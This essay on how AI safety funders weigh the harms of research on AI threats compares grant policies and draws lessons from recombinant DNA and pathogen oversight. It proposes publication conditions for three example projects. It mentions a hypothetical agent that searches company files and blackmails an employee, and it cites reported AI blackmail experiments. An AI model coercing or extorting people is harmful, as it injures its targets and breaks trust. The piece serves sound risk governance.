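The Cooperative AI Foundation has published the clearest questions for assessing a project's risks. Its *Assessment Criteria* lists risk as one of five criteria, alongside impact, feasibility, neglectedness and cost-effectiveness. Assessors consider whether a project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants are managing that risk well. The Foundation also acknowledges that the ability to make commitments is dual-use.

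But the 2026 joint call, which offers far more money, lists eight considerations for judging proposals without including whether the project itself could do harm. The list does include scientific quality, the team's expertise and whether the project would help people control risks from AI. Individual funders may add their own conditions. Adding the Foundation's existing question about risk to the shared list would have taken very little effort.

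The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to support this kind of work, has stopped accepting applications, as EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms. Its managers intend to give away the remaining money in a last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. *Closing the LTFF* reports that some of them will continue making grants elsewhere, including through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

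That fund does have a stated policy on harm. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* notes that start-up investors usually risk only their money, whereas a bad grant can do active damage. The fund therefore tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of a large downside. It is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. Each application goes to one lead assessor, who writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost.

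EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes this funding as early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure". That tolerance is less suitable for projects on threats, because their failures could do harm. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund aims to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why, which could show how it treats such projects.

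It is harder to tell from outside how Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund weigh possible harm. In its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Coefficient Giving marked its favourite topics and set a high bar for some others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised some of its 2026 rounds around themes. These preferences show what the funders hope to support, but an applicant working on threats also needs to know what would make them refuse a grant, or what conditions they would attach.

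### Lessons from biology

Biologists have faced similar decisions for decades. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Early this century, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice about publishing them, after two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues use both cases to show that a profession can limit unilateral action without new laws.

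Governments have since added their own rules, though American policy has been unsettled. A 2024 federal policy covered government-funded experiments on listed pathogens that might have certain dangerous results, such as making a germ spread more easily. Researchers had to identify such experiments, and their institutions had to review them and plan how to reduce the risks. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

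Funders of research on threats could copy the basic procedure, in which researchers flag a possible danger before they start and somebody else reviews it. The rest of the analogy is weaker, for several reasons:

- A regulator can list dangerous pathogens. Nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous ideas about bargaining, and a proof about commitments may look harmless until someone turns it into software.
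- Someone who reads about a pathogen still needs samples, equipment and laboratory skills. Someone who downloads working code may need only a computer.
- Hardly anyone would welcome a more contagious germ, so biologists mostly disagree about how likely harm is. People who agree on the effects of research on threats may still disagree about whether those effects are bad.
- Universities that handle pathogens have safety committees. Much of the research on threats takes place in small charities, which may have nobody independent to ask.

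A pause like the one before Asilomar would also be hard to repeat. Microbiologists could reach most of the relevant laboratories and knew what they were agreeing not to do. Both would be harder for research on threats, because it overlaps with game theory, security and ordinary work on AI agents. The people most willing to pause might also be the most careful, which would leave the research to less careful people.

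### Three projects

Suppose a funder receives proposals for theoretical work on surrogate goals, a benchmark for negotiating agents, and a public demonstration of AI extortion. These projects differ in their dangers and in the value of publishing them, and a flat 28 per cent discount would ignore those differences.

Keeping the theory of surrogate goals secret would defeat much of its purpose, because surrogate goals work only if potential threateners understand them. The work would give threateners little they could use and would probably not speed up AI development. Its main danger is that bargainers who expect conflicts to do less damage will demand more, and hiding the paper wouldn't help anyone study that problem. DiGiovanni also asks whether an AI could reassure others by adopting a surrogate goal and handing its bargaining over to a successor with that goal, since others would then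 only have to verify the new goal. Research on this question deserves more caution, because a practical way to do this might also let an AI prove that it had made itself enjoy carrying out threats.

The benchmark is more likely to improve AI systems in general, and its danger depends on what it measures. A test of whether an agent makes rash commitments is fairly safe to share, but one that rewards an agent for getting the best deal is much closer to a training programme for hard bargainers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* favours measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of an ability. For example, a benchmark could deduct points when an agent wins by threatening its opponent, though a developer could ignore the deduction and train on the rest of the score.

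A well-designed benchmark can make this problem worse. In its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to explain why AI systems won't soon reach the top score, and suggests a sliding scale of difficulty. Such a scale keeps a benchmark informative for longer, but it also lets developers train against it for longer. The guidelines don't mention keeping benchmarks private, and the 2026 joint call welcomes research that produces open tools.

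Suppose researchers want to build an agent that searches an invented company's files, finds something compromising and threatens an employee, then show the results to legislators. The legislators need to see that the agent can do this, but they don't need working code or the instructions that made it effective. Anthropic's blackmail experiments have already made the general point, so a new demonstration should have to show something they didn't, such as whether people actually pay. A less dramatic project may be more useful, such as Sophia Hatz's work on coercion, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which will include modelling the risks at different levels of ability and doesn't require a public demonstration.

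These differences suggest different conditions for each grant:

| | Theory of surrogate goals | Negotiation benchmark | Extortion demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to publish | Everything, after review of any practical way to verify goals | The method, scores and a few sample questions | What happened and how to defend against it |
| What to withhold | Usually nothing | The full question set and any training environment | The working agent, its instructions and its code |
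| Who approves release | The authors, except for verification methods | The funder, with advice from an independent tester | A majority of a panel that includes other funders and likely targets |
| First stage | Not needed | A small trial of whether training on the questions improves unrelated skills | A written plan, with a search for existing evidence |
| Most useful critic | Someone looking for ways the method could raise demands | An engineer who trains commercial agents | A security specialist who investigates extortion |

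All of these conditions have to be in place before the researchers release anything, because deleting the material afterwards could draw more attention to it, as it did on LessWrong in 2010.

If the extortion researchers insist on releasing the working agent, the funder should refuse and tell other funders why. Suppose four other funders might back the project, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 59 per cent. If the first funder's explanation halves each funder's chance of error to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one approves it falls to 34 per cent. The explanation can describe the kind of harm and the condition the researchers rejected without including the method.
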